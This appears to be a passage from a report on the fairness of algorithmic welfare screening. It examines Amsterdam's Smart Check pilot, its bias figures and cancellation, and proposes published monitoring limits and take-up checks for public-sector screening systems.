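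The researchers studied the register, not the systems, so some departments may train their staff well without recording it there. Government employees are the users of 86% of the systems, and many of these systems do routine jobs such as translation or searching documents, which may need little explanation. But a person whom a system has refused or flagged would learn little from most entries. She needs to know which decisions the system affects, how often it is wrong about people like her, who can overrule it and where to appeal.

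### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care over its welfare screening system than almost any other city. The main account is an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and this may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out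 of debt collection.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits. It was a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that might stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. Amsterdam promised in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

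The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. After the council's members first saw the plan in autumn 2021, the city reduced the number of facts the model used and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that running an algorithm on every application was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

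Amsterdam first tried the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
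| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 1.7 times as likely, so the city's measure understated the gap for those applicants.

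To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases in which investigators had found a problem less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases without a problem. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in the city's own tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

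The live pilot took place in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The table shows whom each version wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Corrected model in tests | Corrected model in the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Not checked | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

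The model also failed at its main task. It flagged more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. One possible reason, according to Lighthouse Reports, is that more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many cases had problems. The city could have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag. It is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

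Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size therefore could not establish whether the model was fair.

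The project team wanted to keep testing for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that the pilot was over, and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers alone, although its own analysis had found they were biased too.

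Two months later the city also abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. A new advisory council has up to 12 seats, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of them for clients or their organisations.

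The city's public descriptions of Smart Check leave out most of this. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the old council with "valuable input", but its summary does not mention that the council wanted the project stopped. The entry in the Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use but gives no results from the pilot. It still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do, although the city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended.

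### Did fair design fail in Amsterdam, or did the safeguards work?

Critics see Smart Check as proof that fairness can't be engineered into this kind of system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting the bias against migrants overall could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The corrected model did become less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked for bias. De Zwart also asked whether a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do in future, which no test could answer. If the city had listened to the Participation Council in March 2022, it would have saved much of the money and more than a year of work.

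The project's defenders can reply that the safeguards worked as intended. The city found the first bias in a trial that harmed nobody. It then limited the live test to a few months, measured the results by group and stopped. It also gave its code to journalists and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. By comparison, the Dutch tax office used its risk model on childcare benefits for more than six years.

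These views are compatible, since the design failed and the safeguards kept the failure small. But the safeguards were weaker than they look. During the pilot, the model wrongly flagged real applicants. The register entry provided for a decision after the pilot but didn't specify what result would lead to stopping, so stopping depended on an alderman who was willing to refuse his own staff the extra year they wanted. Another politician might have granted it.

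Stopping did not make the service fair either. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the Pulitzer Center's reporters why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. An office can avoid this double standard by monitoring both the AI and its staff. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city has since planned to add random checks to those staff choose to make, to see whether bias affects their choices.

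De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The city has taken a step in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, it has used a tool since July 2025 to identify requests for tax relief that qualify. An employee still decides every case. If the tool misses somebody, they may wait longer for relief, but the mistake doesn't lead to an investigation.

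### Limits set before launch

Good tests before launch did not predict how Smart Check would behave in use. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. An office should therefore launch in stages and monitor several things for each group.

| What to watch | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
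|---|---|---|
| Error rates, from re-deciding a random sample | Whether the system is wrong more often about this group | Small groups vary a lot by chance |
| Take-up among people entitled to the service | Whether people are staying away | Estimates of who is entitled may be old |
| Refusals | A sudden change, before anyone has re-decided the sample | Groups may differ in how many are entitled |
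| Appeals | Mistakes with a common cause | The people worst affected may not appeal |
| Complaints | Rudeness, confusion and faults nobody thought to measure | A low number may mean that people have given up |

Amsterdam's figures show why an office has to break these numbers down. According to the letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, residents made 301 complaints in three years about how welfare staff had treated them. The city did not sort them by type, and since 2020 it had recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the subject. Its overall satisfaction score for handling applications was 8.0 out of 10, but most of the people it had refused gave it a failing mark. Complaints may be an even weaker signal when software makes the mistakes, because research cited by Laux and colleagues found that people are less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person.

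Each measure needs a limit that triggers action, and the office should publish it before launch, when nobody yet has a failing project to defend. Suppose a benefits office decides that its screener may wrongly refuse at most 5% of the entitled people in any group. In one small group, seasonal farm workers, about 100 entitled people apply each quarter. Independent officials decide all the group's applications again and count the wrongful refusals.

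A screener with a true error rate of exactly 5% would, by chance, wrongly refuse six or more people in 38% of quarters. Instead of acting whenever the count goes above five, the office therefore sets an amber limit and a red one, like the "traffic-light" displays described in *Towards algorithm auditing*.

| Wrongful refusals out of 100 | What the office does | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 10% |
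|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 (green) | Carries on | 87% | 21% |
| 8–9 (amber) | Reads every wrongful refusal and looks for a common cause | 10% | 25% |
| 10 or more (red) | Lets only caseworkers refuse this group until it has repaired the screener | 3% | 55% |

A screener that meets the standard rarely crosses the red limit, but in any one quarter the limit misses nearly half of the screeners that wrongly refuse people at twice the rate the office allows. A yearly limit catches most of these. If the office withdraws any screener that makes 29 or more wrongful refusals among 400 people in a year, it would withdraw one with a true rate of 5% about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% about 98% of the time. By the end of the year, though, the screener with the 10% rate would have wrongly refused about 40 farm workers.

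The amber limit matters because of that delay. If officials read eight wrongful refusals and find that all eight people were paid in one lump sum after the harvest, they have found a fault, regardless of the statistics, and can repair it straight away. Some mistakes, such as cutting off a dying patient, should also trigger action the first time they happen.

False alarms become more likely as an office monitors more groups. With ten groups of this size, all with true rates of exactly 5%, at least one would reach the red limit by chance in about two years out of three. A red result therefore stops automated refusals for one group rather than ending the whole project. If the caseworkers are as fast and accurate as the screener, a false alarm doesn't harm that group, so an office with a good second route can set stricter limits.

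The office also needs a fair way to compare the screener with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports notes that during Amsterdam's pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. An office could have caseworkers screen a random tenth of applications for as long as the screener is in use. If the screener does no better than the caseworkers after a year, the office should withdraw it even if it has broken no other limit, because it adds risk for little benefit.

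Finally, each limit should have a named official who must act and a deadline for acting. If the office later finds that a limit was badly chosen, it can change the limit, but it should do so publicly, with reasons, and before it sees the next set of results.

### When the people it fails stop applying

A system can also stay within its error limits because the people it treats worst have stopped applying. Suppose 200 people in a group are entitled to a benefit. Half have simple records, and the screener wrongly refuses 2% of them. The other half have complicated records, and it wrongly refuses 20% of them. Everyone applies in the first year. By the second year, 80 of the people with complicated records have heard about the refusals and don't apply.

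| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who apply | 200 | 120 |
| Wrongful refusals, simple records | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Wrongful refusals, complicated records | 20 of 100 | 4 of 20 |
| Error rate among applicants | 11% | 5% |
| Entitled people who receive the benefit | 178 | 114 |

Nobody has changed the software, and 64 fewer people get the benefit, but the error rate has more than halved and now meets the 5% limit. Appeals and complaints will probably fall too, because there are fewer wrongful refusals. If the office surveys its current claimants, it may even find that trust has risen.

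The damage can grow if the office retrains the screener on recent applications, since only 20 of them come from people with complicated records. The screener may get worse at judging these people, and more of them may then leave.

A stopping rule based on take-up would catch this, since the share of entitled people who receive the benefit has dropped from 89% to 57%. But household surveys can take a year or more to show such a fall. The office can look for earlier signs in its own files, such as people who abandon an application or who claimed every winter until this one. Advice charities and food banks may notice even sooner.

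When any of these signs appears, the office should contact a sample of the people who left, through someone they trust if necessary, and ask why. Some will have found work or moved away. For those who left because of the screener, the office can have a caseworker take a new claim and pay them what they missed. Until it has done this, it shouldn't treat the lower error rate as a reason to relax its checks.
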